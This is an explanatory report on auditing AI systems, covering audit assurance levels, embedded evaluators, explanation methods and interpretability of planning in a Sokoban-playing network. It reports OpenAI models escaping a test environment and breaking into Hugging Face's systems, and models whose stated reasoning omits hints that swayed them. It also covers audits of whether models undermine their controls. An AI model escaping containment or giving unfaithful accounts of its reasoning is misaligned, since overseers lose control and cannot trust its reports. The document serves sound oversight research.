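At AAL-1, auditors might find that a model can write working code for a cyberattack, but they would miss a model the company had not mentioned. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests and check that they are examining the deployed version. They can catch careless work and selective reporting, though probably not sustained fraud. At AAL-3, they should detect most concealment. AAL-4 is meant to work even against a company with the money and motive to cheat. Brundage and colleagues compare it to the verification of arms control treaties.

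They estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit costs $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. AAL-3 and AAL-4 could cost several million dollars a year. In January 2026 they considered AAL-3 very difficult at best and AAL-4 infeasible. They recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for all companies of this type and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

The levels would be excessive for most welfare or hiring systems, but auditors of those systems should also state what they accepted without checking. Readers of an audit report need to know if a contractor chose the test cases, or if the auditor had only the contractor's word for which version was in use.

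### Trade secrets, privacy and security

Companies have legitimate reasons to restrict access. Cen and Alur consider the training procedure arguably the most valuable intellectual property behind a commercial AI product. Training data may contain personal information, such as patients' medical histories. A thief who obtained the weights could use the model without the developer's safeguards. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have had research secrets stolen.

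Limiting auditors to black-box access reduces these risks but does not remove them. Goyal and colleagues note that people have used ordinary query access to work out a model's characteristics, extract training data and train rival models. Every kind of access therefore needs controls.

A developer can use technical restrictions to let auditors run white-box analyses on its own servers without letting them copy the weights. It can also give them a mock model and mock data for writing their tests, and then run those tests on the real system. Amsterdam's officials handled the journalists' tests of Smart Check in much the same way.

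Under these arrangements, some combinations of results would still let an auditor reconstruct the weights, so Casper and colleagues want a process for settling disputes over individual requests. The tools are also immature. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute tried one that protects both the model and the auditor's tests, but only on small systems not in commercial use.

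Auditors can also work at the developer's premises. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors to nuclear sites, and companies considering a merger often use "clean rooms", where a separate team studies confidential files. Contracts can penalize leaks and bar auditors from working for competitors. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer's own employees may pose a greater risk than auditors, since competitors regularly recruit them.

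Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, recommend placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to that of employees doing the same work. They accept that evaluators on site may see more secrets, some by accident, and suggest supervision, vetting and limits on what evaluators can take away. They would let a company remove sensitive details from a report, but not findings that are merely unfavourable.

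The first trials were small. In March 2026, one person from the evaluation group METR spent three weeks testing some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. That summer, METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face's systems. According to Goyal and colleagues, the three researchers had six days and seven agreed questions, they could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove any non-public information from their report. Security can justify removing some details, but such a broad right also lets a company remove embarrassing findings.

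More than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), which calls for evaluators to have full editorial control, receive no payment that depends on their findings, and disclose the access they had. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its first assessors. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee level" access, but the pilot appeared much more restrictive.

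Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) set out a plan for six people to spend four months at OpenAI, investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that by early December Apollo was complaining that OpenAI had narrowed the work, and that other researchers warned the limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definite finding. According to Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026), Apollo's head of research said OpenAI had reduced the scope to one part of one model's training, which OpenAI called a mischaracterisation. Apollo had at least secured the right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work, so if it finds no sign of sabotage, readers can learn how much of the system it was able to examine.

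## Explanations of single decisions and when they can be trusted

An audit can establish how often a system errs, but someone whose loan application a bank has refused wants to know why it was refused. To explain the decision, the bank can use a model simple enough for people to read, or keep an opaque model and run a separate program that analyses the decision afterwards. If the system is a language model, the bank can also prompt it to explain the decision.

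An explanation that names the wrong cause does not satisfy whatever moral claim the applicant has to reasons. Faithfulness is hard to check, however, because usually nobody knows the true cause. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, therefore judge an explanation by whether it helps predict what the system would do with a different input. For example, if the bank attributes its decision to a low income, the same application with a higher income should get a better result.

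### Models that people can read

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build readable models for such decisions instead of trying to explain opaque ones. One of the paper's examples is a model that predicts whether police will arrest a person within two years. It predicts an arrest for these groups and for nobody else:

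- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences
- anyone with more than three prior offences

Anyone can apply these rules by hand, and the rule that fits a person is the explanation. An algorithm called CORELS learned them from records in Broward County, Florida. It looks for the list of rules with the lowest value of:

share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

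If λ is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only when the rule cuts the error by at least one percentage point. On the Broward County data, the resulting model has error rates similar to those of COMPAS, a secret formula that needs more than 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of these entries, about 73% of COMPAS surveys will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

Rudin also argues that a separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere, because if it matched the model perfectly, the developer could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong for one person in ten, and nobody can tell which people those are. Even an explanation that reproduces the model's outputs may calculate them differently. Rudin thinks ProPublica overlooked this when it approximated COMPAS with a formula that included race and concluded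 that COMPAS depended on race. In these data, race correlates with age and criminal record, so a model that uses only age and criminal record could produce the same pattern.

Rudin argues that readable models are often not significantly less accurate than opaque ones when the data consist of meaningful facts, such as age or number of arrests, though many developers assume otherwise. In a project to predict failures in New York's electricity grid, the algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1%. The team gained more by reading its models, which revealed errors in the data that it could correct. Rudin suggests banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions when an equally accurate readable model exists. A weaker proposal would require anyone introducing an opaque model to report how well readable ones perform.

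The usual reply is that this evidence does not extend to images, language or planning. A camera image is made of millions of brightness values that mean nothing on their own, so a short list of rules about them would be useless. Rudin accepts that deep learning has greatly improved computer vision, but thinks developers can build some kinds of readability into vision models without losing accuracy. For many of these tasks, the best opaque model may be more accurate than any readable one. The gap can be large even with tables of patient data, as it was between the neural networks and logistic regression in the pneumonia project.

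Rudin's proposed ban would not apply in such cases, because it applies only when an equally accurate alternative exists. It would matter most for systems that score defendants, borrowers or benefit claims, where it seems fair to make the developer show that a readable model is less accurate.

### Whether readable models help people catch errors

A readable model may still not help the person who uses it. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, but only some people saw the model's formula. In both groups, the model used either two features of the apartment or eight.

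People who saw the two-feature formula were best at guessing the model's predictions, so they had understood it. Yet they followed those predictions no more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model without its formula, even though following the model would have made their estimates more accurate.

People who could see a formula were also worse at correcting a serious error. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Everyone estimated too high, but people who had seen a formula stayed closer to the model's prediction.

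The likely reason is that the formula gave people too much to look at. In the last experiment, a note that the apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference. People who saw a formula also corrected errors better in an experiment where they made their own estimates before seeing the model.

These results are compatible with the pneumonia project, where people found the asthma rule by reading the model. Those readers were looking for faults in the model, while the participants in the price experiments judged one apartment after another, much as a caseworker judges claims. Readable models may therefore help auditors more than caseworkers. An agency could help its caseworkers by flagging unusual claims and asking them to record their own view before they see the score. The participants in the price experiments were laypeople, and trained staff might do better, but an agency should test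 this before relying on it.

### Dividing a score among its causes

Feature attribution is a common way to explain an opaque model. It gives each input a number that is supposed to measure how much that input contributed to the result. A popular method, SHAP, uses the Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing a payoff among players. The Shapley value of feature i is:

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

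Here n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that excludes i. The term v(S) is the model's average output when the features in S have the applicant's values and the others vary as they do in a reference population. The formula gives the average change in v when feature i is added, taken over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

Suppose a bank's model uses only income and debt. The average score in the reference population is 60. It is 50 with the applicant's income, 40 with her debt and 10 with both. With two features there are only two orders, so each has a weight of one half:

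income: ½ (50 − 60) + ½ (10 − 40) = −20

debt: ½ (40 − 60) + ½ (10 − 50) = −30

The two numbers add up to −50, the difference between her score and the average. This property is called completeness. The bank could tell her that debt counted most against her and that income also lowered her score.

She cannot conclude from the attribution that earning more would raise her score. Suppose another model uses only income, and the bank compares an applicant who earns £30,000 and scores 60 with a reference person who earns £20,000 and scores 50. A complete method must credit the applicant's income with +10. The score may rise steadily with income, in which case a pay rise would help the applicant. But it may also climb to 70 at £25,000, fall to 60 at £30,000 and keep falling, in which case the attribution would still be +10 but a pay rise would lower the applicant's score.

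Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version of this result. It covers every method that is complete and also linear, which means that a feature that does not interact with others gets the same attribution as it would alone. SHAP and another popular method, Integrated Gradients, have both properties. Suppose someone uses the attribution to decide whether the model behaves in a certain way near the applicant's case, for example whether its score rises with income. Sensitivity is the chance of detecting the behaviour when it is present, and specificity is the chance of correctly reporting that it is absent. For models as flexible as a moderately complex neural network, the theorem states:

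specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Someone who ignores the model and guesses can do equally well. The theorem concerns the worst case among all possible models, so it doesn't show how often attributions mislead people about real models. To find out, the researchers trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. They asked whether raising a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the experiments. Simpler methods, which examine only small changes around one case, sometimes did much better on tables but were no better than guessing on images.

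Attributions give the right answer for linear models, but people can already understand those models without them. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and observing the output. In one example, an auditor checks whether a 5% change in any of ten features moves the output by more than 1%. If there is a known limit on how fast the output can change, about 20,000 queries would let the auditor detect over 90% of models this sensitive, with no false alarms. An applicant cannot run that many queries on a bank's model, though the bank easily can.

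### Saying what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision, such as "with £3,000 more income you would have been accepted". A program finds one by searching for an input that is close to the applicant's but gets a different result. The bank can confirm the explanation by running the changed application through the model, and the applicant may be able to act on it.

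One problem with counterfactual explanations is that a single decision usually has many of them. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022) reports more than 100 different ones for each person in a German dataset with 20 facts about each borrower. A bank might tell an applicant to earn more when it could equally have told her to ask for a smaller loan.

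An applicant who spends a year following the bank's advice could be rejected again if the bank has replaced its model. Bordt and colleagues generated counterfactuals for a typical borrower with one type of model, then tried them on another type that had reached the same decision, and fewer than half still worked. Changing one of the applicant's circumstances also usually changes others. A new job may pay her £3,000 more but reduce her years with her current employer to zero, which the model might count against her.

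### When the explainer has something to hide

Bordt and colleagues distinguish between cooperative and adversarial settings. An engineer debugging a model wants the most informative explanation available, but a bank that has refused a loan has reason to prefer an explanation the applicant cannot challenge, and it can usually find one without lying.

The bank can first choose the explanation method. The researchers applied four attribution methods to the same prediction by the same model and got clearly different results. SHAP gave a large weight to the first of 12 features, while DiCE gave the most weight to the ninth. The bank also chooses the model. On a diabetes dataset, two types of model agreed on 94% of predictions, but SHAP could explain the same prediction differently for each model. For SHAP, the bank must also choose a reference population. In an artificial example, the main cause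 of a decision changed from one feature to the other when the researchers compared the person with everyone instead of only with their own group.

No test can identify the correct explanation of a complicated model's decision, because there is no single true way to divide credit for the decision among the model's inputs. An examiner must query the model to check whether an explanation is consistent with it. Bordt and colleagues conclude that an examiner who can query the model should ignore a bank's explanations and test the model directly, for example for discrimination.

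This is good advice for a regulator, but it does not help an applicant who has no access to the model and wants to know what to do next. A counterfactual that the bank has tested is useful to her even if the bank picked it from a hundred others, but she should not take it as evidence that the bank treated her fairly. Regulators could reduce the bank's freedom to choose an explanation by fixing the method and reference population in advance, although the bank would still choose the model.

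### Why the planner chose one action and not another

People who disagree with a plan often ask why it contains one action instead of another they expected. Early work on answering these contrastive questions dealt with hand-built planners, in which people write down every possible action with its conditions and effects. *Towards Providing Explanations for AI Planner Decisions* (Borgo, Cashmore and Magazzeni, 2018) takes its questions from a 2017 research agenda by Fox and colleagues. It describes XAI-PLAN, a program that lets a user replace an action in the plan with another that is possible at that point. The planner then makes a new plan around the user's action, and the user compares the two plans.

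In one example, two drivers with two trucks have to deliver two packages to different places. The planner uses both trucks and finishes after 62 units of time. A user who wants to keep a truck in reserve asks why the planner did not load the second package into the same truck as the first.

If the program plans again from the start and requires only that this package goes into that truck, the planner swaps the packages and still uses both trucks, which does not answer the question. If the program plans from the moment after the user's action, one truck delivers both packages and finishes after 104 units. The user learns that one truck is enough but takes 42 units longer.

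This method can also make the alternative look worse than it is, because it keeps the earlier steps of the old plan. In a variation of the example, one driver starts a long walk away from the trucks. The new plan includes a wait for this driver, although the other one could do the whole job, and takes 186 time units. When the program also replans the steps before the user's action, the time falls to 104. Sometimes the user's suggestion is better than the original plan, since planners often cannot find the best solution to a complex problem.

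The same approach can work for a learned planner if an auditor can force an action and let the system plan from there. But the planner would use its own world model to compare the alternatives. If that model wrongly predicts that a lane is blocked, the resulting explanation will be that changing lanes would have caused a delay. This explanation would accurately reflect how the planner chose but not the actual road conditions.

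### Explaining a self-driving car to its driver

In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) explained a learned driving planner in terms of familiar situations. The planner, trained on 80 hours of human driving, scored 146 possible paths at a time and chose the one it rated most similar to human driving. The researchers replaced its final scoring layer with a classifier for concepts such as "close to cyclist", followed by a new layer that scored each path using only the classifier's output. In simulation, the resulting planner, CW-Net, drove almost exactly as well as the original, with differences of less than 1%.

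The team then tested the system in a real car on closed roads, with an experienced safety driver. In three situations, the explanations corrected the driver's understanding of the car:

- **Parked cars.** The car stopped near a passenger pick-up area, and the driver thought the area was the cause. The display showed "close to another vehicle". When the driver moved the car away from some parked vehicles, it set off again.
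- **A traffic cone.** The car stopped beside a cone, which the driver blamed. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although there was none. The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped in the same place.
- **A cyclist.** The car always stopped safely for a cyclist, but the cyclist concept stayed below 1%. The driver became more cautious and began each test at a lower speed. The researchers later found that the planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and that a separate rule-based safety system had stopped the car.

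The cyclist case is the most impressive, because the car's behaviour gave the driver no sign of danger. The parked-car case, however, used a variant in which the original planner drove and the concept classifier only ran alongside it, so the displayed concept played no part in the decision to stop.

The concept names can also mislead. On average, a concept was present in only 23% of the cases where the classifier detected it. In the main version of CW-Net, the classifier's output determines which path the car takes, so the explanation is faithful in that sense, but an output labelled "approaching stopped vehicle" may respond to other things too.

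The researchers also showed videos of the three events to 120 people online. Half saw CW-Net's explanations, and the others read that the car had learned from human experts. Those who saw the explanations agreed less with the driver's mistaken first idea, averaging 3.37 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 5.46 for the others. The researchers did not ask participants to predict what the car would do next, which would have been a stricter test of their understanding.

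### Reasons stated by language models

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text, called a chain of thought, looks like an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets four conditions for the explanation to be faithful: causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness. Roughly, the stated steps must affect the answer and must not leave out any critical cause.

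To test whether an explanation is complete, researchers often ask a model a question, then ask it again with a hint that points to a different answer. If the model switches to the hinted answer, they check whether its reasoning mentions the hint. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) applied this test to 12 models with public weights. Each model answered 498 multiple-choice questions, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The hints influenced the answer in 10,276 cases.

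The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% (ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash) to 89.9% (DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale) of these cases. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. Young also reports earlier results from 2025 by Chen and colleagues, who found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. The rate also varied with the kind of hint. It was only 35.5% for hints that appealed to consistency, and 53.9% for hints that appealed to the models' tendency to agree with the user.

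People who see only a model's final answer learn even less. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the answers. Young suggests that the models recognise a hint's influence and suppress it in their answers. A simpler possibility is that answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. The rates also depend on how researchers identify an acknowledgement. Three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

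Training can make stated reasoning less faithful. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which rewarding a model only for correct answers lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points without changing accuracy. This is a concern because developers can check many answers automatically, which makes such rewards convenient.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to consider a new argument that then determines its answer. The stated argument would be a real cause of the answer, even though the text did not reveal what prompted it. The paper also warns that a model can mention a hint that had no influence on it, so searching the text for mentions of the hint can make reasoning seem either less or more faithful than it is. Its experiments used small models with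 3 to 8 billion parameters.

The objection is a good reason not to treat every unmentioned hint as proof that the reasoning is fake, but it is much weaker when someone needs the reasoning to contest a decision. If a caseworker's hostile note led a model to look for grounds to refuse a claim, the claimant needs to know about the note, even if the model did rely on the grounds it gave.

### Looking for causes that nobody planted

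Hint tests can only reveal how a model handles causes that researchers chose. Karvonen and colleagues used a program called CHIVE to look for causes that occur naturally. It gives a model tens of thousands of prompts, mostly from real users, and picks out surprising responses. An AI investigator then edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways to find out what caused each response.

In one case, Google's model Gemma-3-27B explained code containing a function called randomNum(max, min) and gave the wrong range of possible results in 26 of 30 attempts. When the investigator renamed the parameters "a" and "b", the model made the error in only 1 of 30. It had apparently relied on the original names, which suggested a range that the arithmetic did not produce.

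The researchers also tested three tools that translate a network's internal activity into words or labelled features. Another AI model read a conversation and estimated whether a particular edit would change the behaviour. Its estimates were no better with any of the tools than with the conversation alone. The tools' output usually included both the edited feature and the behaviour but almost never connected them. One tool's output stated a causal link for only 0.6% of the edits that changed the behaviour. The same kinds of tools had worked in earlier tests on models with implanted quirks, so success in such tests may not carry over to ordinary behaviour.

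An auditor with access to the model can make the edit and see what happens. A full CHIVE investigation costs about $1 to $2, so an agency could afford one for many disputed decisions. But Karvonen and colleagues warn that its written explanations are often partly wrong or incomplete, and they themselves rely only on the measured effects of the edits.

### Making a model commit to a plan

Free-form reasoning is hard for a program to check. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) trains a language model to write a short structured plan before each answer. The plan classifies the user's request as harmless, an attempt to get harmful content, or an attempt to extract secret information. It also commits the model to answering, refusing or deflecting, and lists any constraints on the answer. Users do not see the plan, but the developer can log it. The plan records a safety decision about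 one reply, so it is much simpler than the sequence of actions that a planner considers.

A model could learn to write good plans and ignore them. To discourage this, the training reward depends on both the plan and the answer. A correct plan earns 2 points if the answer is safe and loses 2 if it is unsafe. An incorrect plan with a safe answer loses half a point, so the model gains little by refusing everything. An incorrect plan with an unsafe answer scores 0, which is higher, so separate rewards for safe answers have to make up the difference.

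The researchers compared this method with three others on a model with 3 billion parameters, using 900 test prompts:

| Training method | Successful attacks | Harmless requests refused | Answers consistent with the stated action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the answer only | 20.5% | 15.6% | No plan |
| Free-form reasons, then answer | 18.9% | 9.8% | 68.1% |
| Structured plan, rewards simply added | 24.0% | 11.0% | 65.2% |
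| Structured plan, reward depends on both parts | 11.6% | 2.0% | 80.1% |

Attacks succeeded more often with the structured plan alone than with no plan, and the improvement came from linking the rewards. Developers can use the plans to diagnose mistakes, for instance by counting the harmless requests that the model classified as attacks. But about one answer in five still did not match the plan, and the model classified only 72% of requests correctly. The tests covered only single messages, not longer conversations. Jampani and colleagues do not claim that the plan is guaranteed to reflect the model's internal workings.

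### Controlling what each step can see

*NormCode* (Guan, Li and colleagues, 2025) presents a language for writing plans, designed to make longer plans auditable by controlling the flow of information. In an ordinary language-model agent, text from earlier steps accumulates, and it can be hard to tell what the model received at a given step. In NormCode, every step must declare its inputs and receives nothing else. A simple step has three lines, which name the result ("summary"), the operation ("summarize the text") and the input ("raw document"). If the next step declares only the summary as its input, it cannot use the original document.

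The system numbers every step and stores its inputs and outputs. It separates steps that call a language model from steps that only select or rearrange data, which always give the same result. An auditor can therefore see which steps relied on a model's judgment. A plain-English version of the plan lets a benefits expert, for example, review it before anyone runs it.

Knowing which inputs each step receives lets an auditor rule out some influences on a decision, which a stated reason cannot do. If the step that decides a benefit claim receives the claimant's income and household size but not her nationality, the model cannot have read her nationality at that step, whatever explanation it gives. Nationality could still have an indirect effect if an earlier step received it and estimated her income differently because of it, so the auditor has to trace the inputs back to the start.

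The evidence for NormCode is still thin. Guan and colleagues used it to add numbers of up to 150 digits without error, and to run the program that translates NormCode plans into executable form. The addition plan ran ordinary Python code in the end, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how well language models follow such plans. The researchers had not yet compared NormCode with other agent software. They acknowledge that their checks cover a plan's structure and not whether it achieves its purpose. A plan with perfect records can still apply the wrong eligibility rule, and the log does not record how the model reached its result within a step.

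### What a matching plan and answer leave unproved

Suppose an agent writes that it will refuse a request and then refuses it. The written plan may have caused the refusal, or the network may have settled on refusing before it wrote anything and then produced a matching plan. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* cites research that found models deciding on answers before generating their reasoning. A program that compares the plan with the answer can't show whether the plan caused the refusal, because the two match either way.

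An auditor can test for the difference by editing the plan. If the auditor changes "refuse" to "answer" and the model still refuses, the written plan probably had little influence. If the model now answers, the plan affects its behavior. Researchers have done similar tests on chains of thought by cutting them short or inserting mistakes. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues found the effect on the answer varied greatly from task to task, so an auditor should run such tests on the task people will use the system for.

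Even a plan that passes this test may be incomplete. The model might follow its written plan but have chosen that plan because of the user's name, which the plan never mentions. An auditor who suspected that the name mattered could check by changing it and rerunning the request. Otherwise, the auditor would have to look for the influence in the network's internal activity.

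## Finding the plan inside a trained network

An auditor can edit a plan that a language model has written out, but many learned planners don't write out their plans. A network with no component labelled as a plan may still plan internally, or it may have learned a large set of reflexes that look like planning. An auditor with white-box access therefore has to establish whether there is a plan before asking what it contains.

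Whether a network plans or relies on reflexes affects what the auditor should test. A network that relies on reflexes tends to fail in situations unlike its training data, while one that plans can also combine familiar moves into a sequence nobody anticipated. If staff can read the plan, they can stop an action before the system carries it out.

### Sokoban and the DRC network

Much of the evidence comes from Sokoban, a puzzle game in which a player must push four boxes onto four targets on a small grid with walls. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle impossible to solve.

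Researchers have most closely examined the Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a 2019 network design that carries a memory from one move to the next. The memory has the same layout as the board, and each of its three layers stores a list of 32 numbers for every square. The numbers at the same position in every square's list form a channel, so the three layers have 96 channels. Before each move, the network updates all three layers in three rounds, called ticks.

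The DRC has no search procedure in its code and no separate world model. Yet it solves more puzzles if researchers make it wait a few steps before its first move, as one would expect of a planner. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tests whether it plans by looking for evidence that it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and is influenced by them when it acts.

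### Probing for future moves

The researchers first guessed that the network might represent a plan as answers to two questions about each square for the rest of the game: from which direction will the player next step onto it, and in which direction will the player next push a box off it? The possible answers were up, down, left, right and never. They could find the correct answers by letting each game finish.

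They then trained probes to predict these answers from the network's memory. For each possible answer k, the probe calculates a score:

l_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of 32 numbers at the square, and w_k is a list of 32 weights the probe learns for that answer. The probe picks the answer with the highest score. With five answers, the probe has 160 weights, far too few to solve Sokoban by itself. The training data came from 3,000 games and the test data from 1,000 games on a separate set of puzzles.

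A probe might still succeed by predicting likely moves from the positions of the walls and boxes. To check this, Bush and colleagues trained baseline probes on the raw board instead of the network's memory. The memory probes did far better. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to the input helped the baseline probes a lot but barely helped the memory probes, so the network seems to store its prediction about a square at that square's position in memory.

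The researchers scored the probes with macro F1, which gives each of the five classes equal weight and penalises both false and missed detections. Plain accuracy would have been misleading because the player never touches most squares, so a probe that always predicted "never" would usually be right.

### Watching the plan form

The probe's outputs for all the squares form a map of arrows, which the researchers redrew as the game went on. In some puzzles, the arrows first led a box through a corridor where the player could not get behind it to push, then switched to a longer route. In others, the arrows first led two boxes to the same target, then led one to a different target. When the researchers added a wall across a route mid-game, the arrows went around it. When they removed a wall to open a shortcut, the arrows changed in some puzzles but not in others.

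The researchers picked these examples, so they do not show how often the network revises a plan, but two measurements are more convincing. In 1,000 games, the researchers made the network wait for five steps, or 15 ticks, and the map became a better predictor of its later moves as the ticks passed. They also built puzzles in which the obvious first push blocks a corridor that has another box at its far end. The network solved at least half of these puzzles without waiting when the corridor was two squares long, but needed three waiting steps to do so when it was 14 squares long. This fits a process working backwards from the far end one stretch at a time.

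### Altering the plan

Finally, Bush and colleagues changed the plan and observed what the network did. They used puzzles with a short route, which the network normally took, and a longer one. To make the network take the longer route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the memory at squares on the short route, and the weights for the desired direction at the start of the long one:

new g = g + w_k

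The edit counted as successful only if the network then solved the whole puzzle by the longer route. The researchers used 200 puzzles in which the player had to take the longer route and 200 in which a box did. Each set consisted of 25 designs in eight orientations. As a control, the researchers repeated the edits with random weights of similar size.

| Layer edited | Player takes detour, probe's weights | Player takes detour, random weights | Box takes detour, probe's weights | Box takes detour, random weights |
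|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random edits alone often pushed the network onto the longer route, so the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is much weaker evidence than it appears. The other results are hard to explain unless the network uses the stored directions to decide where to go. After successful edits, the map of arrows also changed to show the new route.

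Saved copies of the network (checkpoints) from early in training gave further support. The network began to benefit from waiting at about the same point that probes could first read its plans. An auditor can repeat this check only if the developer kept the checkpoints.

### Why a probe alone proves little

A probe can find information that the network contains but does not use. An observer can predict a car's turn from its indicator light, but switching on the light will not turn the car. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured how large the gap can be between what a probe finds and what the network uses. They trained several probes on their own DRC, using difficult puzzles, and then edited the memory to change each probe's answer. The third column gives the share of edits that changed the network's action to match the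 new answer. The last column gives a more generous measure, which counts a success if any of the alternatives they tried worked.

| What the probe predicts | F1 score for prediction | Edits that worked, on average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of the next push from a square | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player's next move from a square | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
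| Which box is next | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target is next | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box predicted slightly better than the one for the player's direction, but neither gave much control over the network. An auditor who reported only the second column could claim to have found four parts of a plan, though the evidence supports only one of them well. Even for that part, the network tended to ignore edits that would have trapped a box, and it usually returned to a better plan when the researchers stopped editing.

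Interpretability methods can also find structure where there is none. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) takes its title from a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner. The standard analysis found brain regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures, because it tested many regions without correcting for the number of tests. According to Méloux and colleagues, probes, feature attribution and even causal analyses have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. They recommend testing each explanation against explicit alternatives and reporting its uncertainty.

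An intervention is therefore much better evidence than a prediction, but it also needs controls. An auditor should choose the concepts before seeing the results, run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the network, and compare each edit with a random one of the same size.

The opposite mistake is concluding that something is absent because a probe did not find it. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the DRC held several plans at once and chose between them, though they had low confidence in this result. A year later, a closer look at the same network found both.

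### Reading the plan without a probe

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) took that closer look in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*. They inspected all 96 channels by hand and could read much of the plan directly. One channel, for example, is active on squares from which the player will later push a box down. They classed 59 channels as path channels, which hold the future routes of the boxes, the player or both. Of the other 37, eight mark the positions of targets and other objects, eight hold the next move, and the researchers could not tell what the remaining 21 do.

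To test this classification, the researchers set the stored values of a group of channels to zero at each step and let the network recalculate them from the current board. The channels could still respond to the board but could not carry a plan forward. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. The larger size of the first group might account for some of the difference, so they repeated the test with 37 randomly chosen path channels and still found a 41.3% drop.

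They also edited channels during 10,000 moves to try to make the network take a different action. This worked in 86.3% of cases for the box-movement channels and 53.2% for the player-movement channels. The second figure is lower partly because those channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and the researchers included moves where the player was pushing one. It is still far above 20.7%, the best result from the 2024 probe for the player's direction. That probe had probably mixed the channels that matter with others that only correlate with them. Edits to the channels for the next move worked about 99% of the time, but this is weak evidence of planning because those channels come just before the action.

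Because each channel has a clear meaning, the researchers could also read the weights that connect the channels, and so work out how the network builds a plan:

1. Some weights respond to boxes and targets and activate path channels on the squares beside them.
2. Other weights extend each path by a square at a time, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets. They extend straight lines more strongly than turns, so a path mostly turns when it can't continue.
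3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The weights that extend a path also carry these values back along it, which erases its last few steps and lets another route develop.
4. If a box has two possible routes, the channels for different directions suppress each other until the more active one wins.

The researchers tested the third step by making the negative values at obstacles positive. In one puzzle, the planned route then ran through a wall. Across 512 puzzles, the edit preserved a failing path in 85.1% of cases for channels that hold distant moves and 48.9% for channels that hold nearer moves. The channels for nearer moves also help choose between routes, which may explain the lower figure.

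### What the account explains and what it leaves out

Knowing the mechanism helped the researchers explain a failure. The DRC could solve zigzag puzzles only on boards up to 15 by 15 squares, because the activity that marks a path fades as the path gets longer. When they multiplied the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2, the network solved zigzags on boards up to 25 by 25.

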